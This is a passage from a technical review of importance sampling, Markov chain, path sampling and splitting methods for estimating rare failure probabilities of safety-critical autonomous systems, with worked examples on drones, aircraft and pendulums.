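$$\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{x_i\in F\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q_k(x_i)}\,\ln q_\theta(x_i).$$

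This is a weighted maximum-likelihood fit to the failing draws. For a normal proposal, the solution is their weighted mean and covariance.

If the current proposal produces no failures, the sum is empty. The method therefore begins with an easier definition of failure and tightens it:

1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal, simulate them, and measure each run's distance to failure.
2. Treat the closest tenth of the runs as failures. If more than a tenth are real failures, use the real definition.
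3. Refit the proposal to these runs, using their weights.
4. Repeat until the real definition applies and the fit stops changing.

In the normal example with failure above 3, two rounds are enough if the tester adjusts only the mean. The highest tenth of draws from N(0, 1) lie above 1.28 and average 1.75, which becomes the new mean. The highest tenth of draws from N(1.75, 1) lie above 3.04, which is past the failure threshold, so the second round uses 3 instead. The weighted mean of the failures is 3.28, the mean of the failure distribution. With N(3.28, 1) as the proposal, the relative variance per run is 3.4, about the same as for N(3, 1). If the tester also refits the variance, the first fit is narrower and the threshold rises more slowly, from 1.28 to 2.28 and then to 3.

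The weights keep the proposal from moving too far. Moss leaves them out because he wants to find extreme failures, not estimate their probability. In the normal example, refitting without weights in the second round would move the mean to 3.48. With the threshold held at 3, the next round would move it to 4.0, and later rounds would move it further, toward failures that almost never occur.

In high dimensions, though, a few runs carry nearly all the weight, so the new proposal is fitted to only a handful of runs. The proposal can also lose a kind of failure by accident. If a batch contains few leftward failures, the next proposal shifts to the right and produces fewer still. The weights can correct this imbalance only while some leftward failures remain in the sample, and once none do, later rounds have no data from which to recover them.

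### SPAIS and its population of runs

Delecki and colleagues' algorithm SPAIS (State-dependent Proposal Adaptive Importance Sampling) keeps the forward divergence but changes both the proposal and the fitting method. The proposal is a normal distribution over the disturbance at one time step, and two small neural networks compute its mean and covariance from the current state.

The fitting procedure needs a comparison between runs that works even when none of them fail. Let d be the distance to failure, with d ≤ 0 for a failed run. SPAIS replaces the indicator of failure with a smooth curve:

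$$\mathbf{1}\{d \le 0\} \;\to\; \frac{1}{1+e^{d/\beta}}.$$

The curve is close to 1 well inside the failure region, ½ at its edge, and close to 0 for safe runs. The parameter β sets its width. Delecki and colleagues use β = 0.01, which makes a safe run at distance 0.2 count about 22,000 times as much as one at distance 0.3. The exact indicator would assign zero to both, giving the program no information about which was closer to failing.

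The algorithm trains the proposal to match the original distribution and draws a population of N runs. It then repeats four operations:

1. Draw N new runs from the current proposal and store their outcomes and importance weights.
2. Compute a smoothed weight for each new run, w̃(x) = p(x)/q(x) × 1/(1 + e^(d/β)).
3. Pair each new run x′ with a member x of the population. Replace x by x′ with probability min(1, w̃(x′)/w̃(x)), and otherwise keep x.
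4. Adjust the neural networks by gradient descent so that the disturbances in the population become more likely under the proposal.

The replacement rule in the third step is the *Metropolis–Hastings* rule from Markov chain sampling. If the proposal stayed fixed and the program repeated the step often enough, the population would follow the smoothed failure distribution. Early on, runs closer to failure replace the others. Once most of the population fails, the curve is nearly flat and replacement depends mainly on p(x)/q(x), so the population moves towards failures that the proposal produces too rarely.

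This population makes the fit less erratic than in the cross-entropy method. Suppose a batch of 1,000 runs contains one whose weight is 1,000 times that of each of the others. In a weighted fit, this run counts for about half the total. In SPAIS it takes up one place in 1,000, although it tends to stay there for about 1,000 rounds because each typical new run has a 0.1% chance of replacing it. The drawback is that the population does not yet follow its target during training. The published algorithm also approximates by comparing a new run's weight with the weight the old run had when it was first drawn. An exact Metropolis–Hastings step would recompute the old run's weight under the current proposal.

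Neither approximation biases the final estimate of μ. The program computes this estimate from every run it has drawn, including those that never entered the population. It applies the exact definition of failure and weights each run according to the proposal that produced it. An imperfect fit therefore affects only the variance, provided that every proposal can produce every failure.

On the inverted pendulum, a single state-dependent normal distribution was enough to cover both kinds of failure. The trained proposal pushes the pendulum further in whichever direction it already leans, so small random movements at the start determine whether it falls left or right. On the same problem, the policy-gradient method with one proposal tended to find falls in only one direction.

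### DiFS and conditioning on robustness

A step-by-step proposal needs the state of the simulator. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) instead presents DiFS, a method that generates the whole input sequence, up to 1,200 numbers, at once with a *diffusion model*. In training, a program adds noise to examples in many small stages until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to undo each stage. The trained network can then turn fresh noise into new examples. In DiFS, the network also takes as input the robustness value that the new run should have.

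Training goes as follows:

1. Draw input sequences from the original distribution, simulate them, and train the model on each sequence together with its robustness.
2. Set a threshold at the median robustness of the batch. For a fighter jet's ground-avoidance system, the threshold is lower, with only 30% of the batch below it.
3. Choose target values at random between the threshold and the failure level. Let the model generate a sequence for each target, and simulate the sequences to find their actual robustness.
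4. Lower the threshold according to the new batch, add the batch to the data, and retrain on the sequences below the previous threshold.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the threshold reaches the failure level.

Each batch held 10,000 sequences. Delecki and colleagues found that running more simulations in total and using a lower threshold helped on the harder problems.

DiFS uses no importance weights, and it can partly do without them because it conditions on robustness. Choosing low targets changes how often each level of robustness occurs in the data, but not which sequences are likely at a given level, so a perfect model would keep their original proportions. A real model has to extrapolate to levels with little training data, and its errors there become training data for the next round. Later rounds do not use p(x) to correct these errors. On a two-dimensional test problem, the model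 needed four rounds with conditioning and eight without.

The choice of target also matters after training. If a tester asks for runs exactly at the failure level, a perfect model returns runs that only just fail. In the normal example, these would all be at x = 3, whereas real failures average 3.28. To reproduce p(x | F), the tester would have to draw targets from the distribution of robustness among real failures.

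The published algorithm returns a sampler but does not estimate μ. Estimating μ would require the density of each generated sequence, which is hard to compute because the same sequence can arise through many different chains of intermediate stages.

### Low-rank mixtures and normalizing flows

Two papers from 2025 keep the cross-entropy method and make its fitting easier. A mixture of normal distributions can represent several kinds of failure, but a full covariance matrix for 200 inputs has 20,100 free parameters. Eight components have about 160,000 in total, and a typical round provides only 2,000 runs to fit them.

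Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, restrict each covariance matrix to the form

$$C = \sigma^2 I + W W^{\top},$$

where W has one row per input and only eight columns. Each component then has the same variance σ² in most directions and extra variance in at most eight. For 200 inputs, this takes about 1,600 numbers per component. The restricted form cannot make a component narrow in just the one direction that leads to failure, but the normal example suggests that this costs little, since moving the centre is enough to bring V down from 740 to 3.4.

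In a test on a 40-dimensional formula with four separate failure regions and a failure probability of about 0.001, the low-rank mixture underestimated μ by 2.4% on average over 50 trials, and the full-rank mixture by 99.7%. On a simulated F-16 with 202 random inputs, the low-rank mixture's estimates were still 49% too low on average and varied widely between trials.

In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) fit the proposal in a transformed space. They train a normalizing flow on plain simulations to learn a reversible map between simulation outcomes and standard normal numbers. The map turns a thin or curved cloud of outcomes into a round one, which a mixture of normal distributions can explore more easily. They fit the proposal in the normal space and map its samples back to simulation outcomes. For a racing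 car drifting round a corner, the average error was −4% with the flow and −96% without it. For an F-16, the errors were −61% and −100%.

These tests do not show that the approach reduces the number of simulations needed. The racing car failed in 0.62% of plain runs, so the 500,000 plain runs used to train the flow contained about 3,100 failures. Counting those failures would have given μ with an error of about 2%. For the F-16, counting the failures among the million training runs would have given an error of 1.5%. The approach could be worthwhile when a tester reuses one flow for many definitions of failure. It also requires the flow to be accurate in the tails, and it requires known failures, because the program represents the failure region by an ellipsoid drawn around them.

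### Half the true probability with a small apparent error

In the earlier example of a system that fails when |x| exceeds 3, the search might find only the failures above 3. If the tester then draws 10,000 inputs from the proposal N(3, 1), about half of them fail, and their weights are moderate. The estimate is close to 0.00135, half the true probability of 0.0027, but its apparent relative error is 1.8%.

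The proposal satisfies the formal condition for importance sampling because its density is positive everywhere. But it produces an input below −3 only about once in a billion draws, and such a draw has a weight of at least 730,000. The estimator is right on average only because these rare draws have such large weights. If one of the 10,000 draws fell below −3, the estimated probability would jump to more than 70. The relative variance per run estimated from the sample is 3.4, but the true value is about 560 million, compared with 369 for plain sampling.

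Repeating the experiment does not help, because every repetition misses the same failures. Delecki and colleagues observed this when they compared a version of the cross-entropy method with SPAIS on the pendulum. The cross-entropy proposal pushed in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 runs each, the method underestimated μ by 54% on average, with a standard deviation of just 5 percentage points.

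Measures of variety can also be misleading. Kruse and colleagues found that, on the F-16 with 202 inputs, their full-rank mixtures produced only aerodynamic stalls, while their low-rank mixtures produced both stalls and collisions with the ground. Yet the full-rank mixtures scored higher on coverage, the share of real failures with a generated sample nearby. The score compared the sensor disturbances, not the resulting flights.

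Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, encounter the same under-coverage in language models. They estimate the probability of rare outputs, down to 10⁻⁹, using a copy of the model with altered parameters as the proposal. They warn that a sample's importance weights cannot establish that the proposal covers outputs missing from the sample. Their training penalty is based on the reverse KL divergence, which can be estimated well from the proposal's samples, but they acknowledge that it does not guarantee coverage either.

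### Defensive mixtures and what they can guarantee

A tester who knows about both kinds of failure can sample from an equal mixture of N(3, 1) and N(−3, 1). This proposal has a relative variance of 3.4, so 340 runs give a relative standard error of 10%. Choosing a proposal is harder when there is a kind of failure that nobody has found.

A *defensive mixture* draws each entire run from the original distribution p with probability ε, and from the fitted distribution otherwise. If ε is 1/2 and the fitted distribution is N(3, 1) in the two-sided example, we expect about seven failures below −3 in 10,000 runs. Each has a weight of almost exactly 2, the maximum, while no failure above 3 weighs more than 0.022. A failure with a weight near 1/ε is therefore a sign that the fitted distribution has missed some of the failures. The estimate now accounts for the failures on the left, but its relative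 variance is 372, no better than plain sampling, because only the runs drawn from p find them.

Lipkis and Agogino suggest a similar check. Because their estimates tend to be too low, they recommend computing a separate upper bound from plain simulations, even if none of those fail.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, turn the cap on the weights into a guaranteed bound. Let S² be the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, counting safe runs as zero. With probability at least 1 − δ,

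$$\mu \le \hat{\mu}_q + \sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3\varepsilon(N-1)}.$$

The square root term accounts for variation in the sample, and the last term accounts for large weights that may be missing from it. The bound holds for any number of runs and any fitted part, however poor. If the fitted part is very good, S² is small and the gap between the bound and the estimate shrinks almost in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N.

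Dietrich and colleagues train a classifier to find the region of random starting states where failures occur, then draw extra runs from that region. For a quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights, the region missed some failures, so they took only 15% of the runs from it. With a million runs, their upper bound on the failure probability was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling. The true probability was about 0.0137, so failures were common enough that a million plain runs would have contained nearly 14,000 of them.

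For very rare failures, the guarantee takes at least as many runs as plain testing. At 95% confidence, the last term of the bound is never below 8.6/N, so certifying a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ takes at least 8.6 billion runs. Plain testing takes three billion runs without a failure, by the rule of three. A sharper inequality could reduce the constant, but not the number of runs needed to rule out a kind of failure that the fitted part never produces. If that kind has probability m, it appears in only a share εm of the runs, so ruling it out with 95% confidence takes about 3/(εm) runs, unless the tester knows something about the system that excludes it.

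## Markov chain sampling of failures and the recovery of their probability

Importance sampling needs a proposal that resembles the failure distribution, and fitting one is hard. A Markov chain can sample p(x | F) without such a proposal. The chain starts at a known failure, makes random changes to it, and after enough steps visits failures in proportion to their original probability p(x). Finding the failure probability μ takes a further calculation.

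### The Metropolis rule for failures

The simplest chain of this kind uses the Metropolis algorithm. From a failing input sequence x, each step goes as follows:

1. Add a random change to x to get a candidate x′. Any change must be as likely as its opposite.
2. Simulate x′. If the run is safe, stay at x.
3. If the run fails, move to x′ with probability min(1, p(x′)/p(x)). Otherwise stay at x.
4. Record the current sequence, even if it is the same as before.

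The chain never needs μ, which cancels from the ratio of failure densities in the third step.

The rule leaves the failure distribution unchanged because the chain moves between any two failures at the same rate in both directions. Suppose failure a is more likely than failure b, and the chain proposes each from the other with probability r. If the chain already follows the failure distribution, it moves from a to b at the rate (p(a)/μ) × r × (p(b)/p(a)) = r p(b)/μ. It always accepts proposed moves from b to a, so these occur at the rate (p(b)/μ) × r, which is the same.

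For the system that fails when a standard normal input exceeds 3, a chain at 3.2 always accepts a candidate at 3.1. It accepts one at 3.5 with probability 0.37 and never accepts one at 2.9.

The chain's efficiency depends heavily on the size of the random change. Lipkis and Agogino draw the change from the original noise distribution, which is workable for the five disturbances in their drone example. With 300 standard normal numbers, such a change lowers ln p(x) by 150 on average, and the chain would accept about three candidates in 10¹⁶. Changes of 0.14 standard deviations would raise the acceptance rate to about 23%, but the chain would then need several hundred steps to become nearly independent of its starting point.

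A better remedy uses the general Metropolis–Hastings rule, which Gandy gives in *MCMC*, a set of lecture slides. It allows asymmetric changes if the acceptance ratio includes the probabilities of proposing the move and its reverse. For standard normal noise, the tester can shrink x slightly before adding fresh noise z:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-c^2}\,x + c\,z.$$

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the change. Without the failure condition, these proposals would reproduce p(x), so the densities cancel from the acceptance ratio and the chain accepts every candidate that fails. The 299 disturbances unrelated to the failure therefore cause no rejections.

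### Starting from the failure that AST found

The chain has to start at a failure because p(x | F) is zero at every safe sequence. A chain started at a safe sequence would have no guidance toward failures and could find one only by chance.

*RL-MCMC*, which Lipkis and Agogino presented in 2025, starts the chain at the failure that AST found. This is meant to avoid a long *burn-in*, the early period when the draws still depend on the starting point, but in high dimensions the chain still has to move away from the mode. If the tester later revises the noise model slightly, the chain can restart from the old failure without a new search.

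A good starting point does not help the chain reach other kinds of failure. If a system fails when |x| > 3, a chain in the right failure region has to jump across the whole safe region to reach the left one. With standard normal changes, this happens about once in four billion steps. A tester who ran ten million steps would almost certainly see failures on only one side.

Lipkis and Agogino's second example has several separate routes to failure. A multirotor drone has to hover at the centre of a square without turning. Its controller corrects only the larger of its two displacements, and a sign error switches off the correction whenever the two are nearly equal. This leaves four diagonal corridors along which random gusts can carry the drone out of the square. Reinforcement learning found the corridors in about 10,000 runs, and the chain then generated failures from them. The chain's draws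 kept some asymmetries of the learned policy, though these faded as sampling went on. A tester can recognise such asymmetries as errors here because, by symmetry, each corridor should account for a quarter of the failures, but most systems offer no such check.

### Following gradients through the simulator

A random change ignores information the simulator could provide about which direction leads to failure. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) instead uses *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which treats the input sequence as the position of a ball on a landscape whose valleys are the likely inputs. At each step, the program gives the ball a random push, uses the slope of the landscape to follow its motion, and proposes its final position. The ball can travel far and still arrive at a likely input, even in hundreds of dimensions.

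The program gets the slope by automatic differentiation, which computes how a small change in each disturbance would affect the outcome. Both the simulator and the system under test must therefore be code that the program can differentiate, which rules out a compiled black box such as ACAS X. But the method changes the whole input sequence at once, so unlike the exact step rule, it does not need a visible Markov state.

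The edge of the failure region is a cliff with no usable slope, so Delecki and colleagues smooth it. They replace the indicator of failure with a normal curve in the distance to failure d(x):

$$\mathbf{1}\{x\in F\}\,p(x) \;\to\; p(x)\,e^{-d(x)^2/(2\varepsilon)}.$$

Failures have distance zero, so they keep their relative probabilities. If a tester discards the safe draws from a converged chain, the rest are exact draws from the failure distribution, but the discarded ones are wasted. In the normal example with failure above 3, 65% of the draws would be failures at ε = 0.01 and 25% at ε = 0.1. Delecki and colleagues found that values of ε from 0.01 to 0.1 work well.

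Smoothing at this level doesn't connect separate kinds of failure. Delecki and colleagues illustrate this with a system that fails when a standard normal input is beyond 5 in either direction. With ε = 0.1, the smoothed density at zero is about 10⁴⁹ times lower than at the edge of either failure region. They therefore run 10 to 30 chains from different starting points, with 1,000 draws each.

The method was tested on a pendulum with a neural network controller, a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and a moon lander with noisy sensors. Failures made up 98%, 78% and 16% of its samples, respectively, compared with 0.3%, 0.05% and 0.003% for plain sampling. In the crosswalk scenario, plain sampling and a gradient-free chain found only collisions caused by sensor noise, while the Hamiltonian chains also found some in which the pedestrian changed course. In the lander's most likely failure,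 the sensors make it seem slightly too low and then too high, so it fails to increase thrust at the critical moment.

Delecki and colleagues report that their method found failures 5 to 10 times faster than the alternatives, but the supporting figures are inconsistent. For the pendulum, the listed failures per second give a speedup of 7 times over plain sampling, while the failure rates and running times give about 30 times.

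The pendulum results also show that pooling several chains can give the wrong proportion of each kind of failure. The failures from plain sampling are exact draws from the failure distribution, and their log-likelihood averaged −18.4. The Hamiltonian draws averaged −24.7, a difference far too large to be chance. Falls in one direction averaged −28.1 and falls in the other −17.4, which implies that about two thirds of the Hamiltonian draws were falls in the first direction, compared with about a tenth of the plain ones. If chains cannot cross between kinds of failure, the share of each kind depends on where the tester started them.

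### Path sampling

Since draws from the failure distribution alone do not determine μ, the tester needs another way to find it. *Path sampling* connects the failure distribution to the original one through a continuous family of distributions. Let d(x) be the smallest distance to failure during a run, with d(x) = 0 if the run fails, and define

$$q_u(x) = p(x)\,e^{-u\,d(x)}, \qquad z(u) = \int q_u(x)\,dx.$$

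At u = 0 this is the original distribution, and z(0) = 1. As u grows, the safe runs lose weight, starting with those furthest from failure. In the limit only the failures remain, and z(u) falls to μ.

Differentiating the logarithm of z gives

$$\frac{d \ln z}{du} = \frac{1}{z(u)}\int -d(x)\,p(x)\,e^{-u\,d(x)}\,dx = -\,\mathbb{E}_u[d(x)],$$

where E_u is the average over the distribution proportional to q_u. Integrating from zero to infinity then gives the failure probability:

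$$\ln \mu = -\int_0^\infty \mathbb{E}_u[d(x)]\,du.$$

A Markov chain can estimate each average without the value of z(u), because its acceptance rule uses only ratios of q_u. In the normal example with failure above 3, the distance is 3 − x for safe inputs, and the exact values are as follows.

| u | Mean distance to failure | Share of draws that fail | ln z(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.1% | 0 |
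| 1 | 2.02 | 1.7% | −2.51 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 20% | −4.98 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 68% | −6.23 |
| ∞ | 0 | 100% | −6.61 |

The last value is ln 0.00135. Most of the decrease happens while most draws are still safe, so a chain that visited only failures would miss that part.

Gelman and Meng (1998), in *Simulating Normalizing Constants*, introduced statisticians to this method, which physicists knew as thermodynamic integration. One standard path they describe, the geometric average of the two densities, fails here because it is zero for every safe run as soon as it gives any weight to 1{x ∈ F} p(x). The path would therefore jump straight to the failure distribution. Using the distance to failure avoids this jump.

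### The variance of the RL-MCMC estimate

Lipkis and Agogino write the same family in terms of a number θ between 0 and 1, with u = −1/ln θ. They also scale the distance to failure so that it is about 1 for an ordinary run. Since du = dθ/(θ ln²θ), the integral becomes

$$\ln\mu = -\int_0^1 \frac{\mathbb{E}_\theta[d(x)]}{\theta \ln^2\theta}\,d\theta.$$

Their program draws values of θ uniformly, runs a chain at each one to estimate the mean distance, and averages the integrand.

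Near θ = 0, the distribution is almost the original one, so the mean distance approaches a positive constant, d̄. The integrand therefore grows like d̄/(θ ln²θ). Its integral from 0 to a small number δ is finite, but the integral of its square is not:

$$\int_0^\delta \frac{d\theta}{\theta\ln^2\theta} = \frac{1}{|\ln\delta|}, \qquad \int_0^\delta \frac{d\theta}{\theta^2\ln^4\theta} = \infty.$$

So the estimate is right on average, but its variance is infinite, even if every chain gives the exact mean distance. For example, the values of u between 0 and 0.1 contribute about 0.1 d̄ to −ln μ, but they correspond to values of θ below e⁻¹⁰. Only one uniform draw in 22,000 lands there, so that draw must account for the interval's whole contribution.

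Lipkis and Agogino assume that the error is roughly normal and estimate its spread from the sample variance. In repeated trials they found that the estimates of ln μ were too high, by about ln 2, or 0.69, standard errors on average. The infinite variance tends to cause such overestimates. The smallest of m uniform draws is typically about 1/m, so a typical estimate misses most of the integral below that point, where the integral is d̄/ln m. Occasionally a very small θ makes the estimate far too low, but it also inflates the estimated standard error by about as much. The error is then only about one standard error, so these rare cases do little to offset the others in the average.

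In the drone example, m was 10,000 and d̄ was about 0.9, so the typical shortfall is about 0.1. The standard error was 0.575, which makes the reported bias about 0.4. The behaviour near θ = 0 can therefore explain only about a quarter of the reported bias.

The chains may account for some of the remaining bias. The program starts each chain at the AST failure, where the distance is zero, and discards none of the early steps, so it underestimates the mean distance. If this makes every mean 1% too low, the estimate of ln μ rises by 1% of its magnitude, or 0.25 for a failure probability of 10⁻¹¹. Neither effect shrinks in proportion to the standard error as m grows, so they do not explain why the bias should settle at ln 2. Lipkis and Agogino call for further study of the bias.

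The infinite variance is easy to avoid because Gelman and Meng allow any density for θ, as long as the tester divides each term by it. In the normal example, drawing u from the density 1/(1 + u)² keeps every term bounded. They also describe running chains on a fixed grid of θ values and combining the results with the trapezoidal rule, which removes the randomness of drawing θ.

Separate kinds of failure affect path sampling differently from importance sampling. At small u, a chain moves freely between them. At large u, it may stay with one kind, but path sampling needs only the mean distance to failure from it. If two kinds are mirror images, this mean is the same for both, so the estimate of μ can be right even if the chain stays with one. If the means differ, the estimate can be too high or too low.

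### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* tightens the definition of failure in a few separate stages. The tester chooses a series of decreasing distances, the last of which is zero. Let F₁ be the event that a run comes within the first distance, F₂ that it comes within the second, and so on. Every run that reaches one level has also reached the levels before it, so with three levels

$$\mu = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\,P(F_3 \mid F_2), \qquad F_3 = F.$$

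If each of these probabilities is 0.01, μ is 10⁻⁶. The tester never has to estimate anything rarer than one in a hundred.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) gives a common approximation for the error in the estimated failure probability. With M runs per level and conditional probabilities p_k, the relative variance is roughly the sum of (1 − p_k)/(p_k M) over the levels. For three levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.01 and 10,000 runs, the relative error is about 17%. Plain sampling would need 34 million runs to match it. Dividing the same 30,000 runs among six levels of 0.1 reduces the error to about 10%. These figures optimistically assume independent draws at every level.

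There are two common ways to produce runs for the next level. *Subset simulation* starts a Metropolis chain from each input sequence that reached the current level and rejects any candidate that falls short of that level. The chains start from many points spread over the region, whereas RL-MCMC starts from one. The other way, which López and Azarbahram use, saves the simulator's state when a run first crosses a level and restarts it several times with fresh randomness. This doesn't require a density p(x), but the simulator must be able to stop and resume.

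López and Azarbahram study wireless networks that fail to recover from a disruption. At each level, their program runs simulations until a chosen number succeed. This protects against running out of successful runs, but it makes the probability estimate slightly too high. Stopping after 100 successes gives a bias of about 1% per level, compared with a random error of about 10%.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) state in *SCARCE* that subset simulation can estimate a probability of 10⁻⁵ with about 10⁵ runs, whereas plain sampling needs 10⁷. They consider the distance to failure the weak point because an expert has to design it for each system, so they replace it with a score based on how close a neural network's internal representation of an input is to those of known failures. On handwritten digits that an image classifier might misread, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than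 with conventional subset simulation. But their program needs labelled failures to construct the score, which a tester of a very reliable system may not have.

Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the estimate can rise above the true probability, and it holds even if the tester decides during the run which level to stop at. The bound does not exclude an estimate that is too low, which is the more dangerous error in a safety assessment.

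Splitting can lose a kind of failure at an early level. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, for example, the run looks far from failure until the last moment, so few such runs survive the first cuts. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, warn that the chains can become trapped in one region and give an inaccurate μ. They choose the intermediate levels so that samples survive in several directions from the starting region. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test automated driving, said that they already use techniques like subset simulation, but that the high dimension of traffic scenarios is a key limitation.

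### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, combine the smooth family of path sampling with the separate stages of splitting. They use the densities q_u(x) = p(x)e^(−u d(x)) at a series of increasing values u₀ = 0, u₁, …, u_K. A population of N input sequences moves through them:

1. Choose the next u as large as possible while the estimated ratio of the new z(u) to the current one stays above a set fraction α.
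2. Resample the population so that sequences closer to failure get more copies.
3. Move every sequence by several steps of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.
4. Train a normalizing flow that maps the new population to standard normal numbers.
5. Estimate the ratio more precisely, and repeat until a large enough share of the population fails.

The failure probability μ is the product of all the ratios and the final share of failures. For the fifth step, the simplest estimate would average e^(−δd) over the old population, where δ is the increase in u. This relies heavily on the few old sequences that are already close to failure. *Bridge sampling* uses both populations:

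$$\frac{z(u_k)}{z(u_{k-1})} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{u_{k-1}}\big[e^{-\delta d(x)/2}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{u_k}\big[e^{\delta d(x)/2}\big]}.$$

Each average now has to account for only half the change between the two distributions. The estimate is accurate when they overlap, and the flow increases the overlap by mapping both to nearly the same shape. The flow also gives the Hamiltonian steps a rounder distribution to explore.

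Sinha and colleagues prove that the number of stages grows like ln μ/ln α. When populations are large and chains mix well, the relative mean squared error is at most 2KD/N, where D depends on the worst overlap between neighbouring stages. The advantage over plain sampling then grows roughly like 1/(μ ln²μ). These last two results do not cover chains trapped in one kind of failure, because such chains mix poorly.

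They compared four methods with equal budgets of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator calls. The table gives the relative error, calculated as the root mean squared error over ten trials. For the two racing programs, this error measures only the spread of the estimates.

| Problem | μ | Plain sampling | Splitting | Bridge, no flow | Bridge with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional formula | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
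| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing program 1 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing program 2 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Other researchers had formally verified the hill-climbing car's neural network controller for starts from rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and it failed about once in 60,000 runs. The failing inputs form a thin, curved region. Splitting did worse than plain sampling there, and the flow halved the error of bridge sampling.

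The rockets had to land within 15 metres of a target in gusts described by 100 random numbers. The designers wanted a failure probability below 10⁻⁵. With this budget, plain sampling could not establish whether the better rocket met the requirement, while neural bridge sampling showed with confidence that it did not. A simulator call in these comparisons includes the gradient, which plain sampling does not use, so equal numbers of calls may not take equal computing time.

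The racing results are the least certain. A simulation took up to a minute, so the reference values come from only two million plain runs, with about 50 failures for the first program and 19 for the second. Because these values are so imprecise, Sinha and colleagues left out the bias. The first program has two distinct kinds of failure, and a method that missed the same one in all ten trials could still have scored well.

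## Experiments in which the exact answer is known

The reference values for the racing programs that Sinha and colleagues tested were too imprecise to show exactly how wrong the estimates were. The error can be measured exactly if the system is simple enough to derive its failure probability μ from theory. An easy way to build such a system is to have it fail when the sum of its disturbances crosses a limit. If the disturbances are independent and normally distributed, their sum is also normal, so μ can be calculated from Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

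### An aircraft drifting off a runway

In the runway problem that Lipkis and Agogino published in 2023, an aircraft approaches a runway in ten steps. It starts to the left or right of the centre line by a random distance with standard deviation 0.1, and at each step a gust moves it sideways by a random amount with standard deviation 0.03. The aircraft does nothing to correct its course. It fails if it arrives more than one unit from the centre line on either side. The variances add up to 0.1² + 10 × 0.03² = 0.019, so

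$$\mu = 2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.019}}\right)\right] = 2\,[1-\Phi(7.25)] \approx 4.023\times 10^{-13}.$$

Plain sampling would take about 2.5 trillion runs to produce one failure.

Lipkis and Agogino used soft actor-critic to train an AST policy for 25,000 runs. The policy learned to push the aircraft off either side of the runway, depending on its position. They then drew 10 million runs from a proposal centred on the policy's gusts, with 5% of the gusts left unshifted. The estimate was 3.253 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.378 × 10⁻¹³. The estimate is 19%, or 0.56 standard errors, below the exact value.

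This apparent success depends on very few runs. The standard error is 42% of the estimate, so the 10 million runs were equivalent to fewer than six equally weighted ones. The starting position can explain this, because the published algorithm shifts the gusts but draws the starting position from its original distribution. In a typical failure, the starting position and the gusts each contribute part of the displacement, so the aircraft starts about 0.54 units (5.4 standard deviations) from the centre line. Only about one start in 12 million is that far out.

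Even if the algorithm chose the gusts perfectly, these unshifted starts would give a relative variance per run of about 100 million, so the relative error after 10 million runs would be about 300%. The reported error is much smaller because the starts that contribute most to the variance lie about seven standard deviations from the mean, and a sample of this size almost never contains one. Repeating the experiment with different random numbers would probably give an estimate that is too low.

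A tester can fix this by treating the starting position as an eleventh disturbance and shifting it together with the gusts. The shift is towards the most likely failure on the left in half the runs and on the right in the other half. The relative variance per run then falls to about 8, so 840 runs give a 10% error.

Lipkis and Agogino were also dissatisfied with the standard error, but for a different reason. A range of three standard errors around their estimate reaches zero, and from this they infer a nearly 50% chance that the failure probability is arbitrarily low. That does not follow, since a normal distribution with this mean and standard error has less than 1% of its probability below zero. They also report that partly trained policies consistently give estimates that are too low, so a tester has to check that training has converged before using the result.

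### A drone that sinks too far

The problem in Lipkis and Agogino's 2025 paper is simpler still. A drone flies 50 metres at 10 metres per second, and every second a gust changes its altitude by a normal random amount with a standard deviation of one metre. The control system has failed and does not respond. The drone must not sink more than 15 metres. The sum of five gusts has variance 5, so

$$\mu = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{15}{\sqrt{5}}\right) = 1-\Phi(6.708) \approx 9.85\times 10^{-12}, \qquad \ln\mu \approx -25.343.$$

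The formula leaves out flights that cross the limit early and recover by the fifth second, but including them would raise μ by less than 0.3%.

Lipkis and Agogino used tree search over random seeds, which has no access to the altitude, because a search with that access would find the answer trivially. After 100,000 search runs, they estimated ln μ by path sampling, with 10,000 Markov chains of 1,000 steps each. The estimate was −25.480, with a standard error of 0.575.

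The estimate of ln μ is 0.137 too low. Since e^(−0.137) is 0.87, the estimated failure probability is 8.6 × 10⁻¹², 13% below the true value. One standard error is a factor of 1.78 in either direction, which gives a range from 4.8 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. A 95% interval is almost a factor of ten wide, so an error as small as 13% was partly luck. Still, plain sampling would need about 300 billion runs for the same precision, roughly 30,000 times as many as this estimate used.

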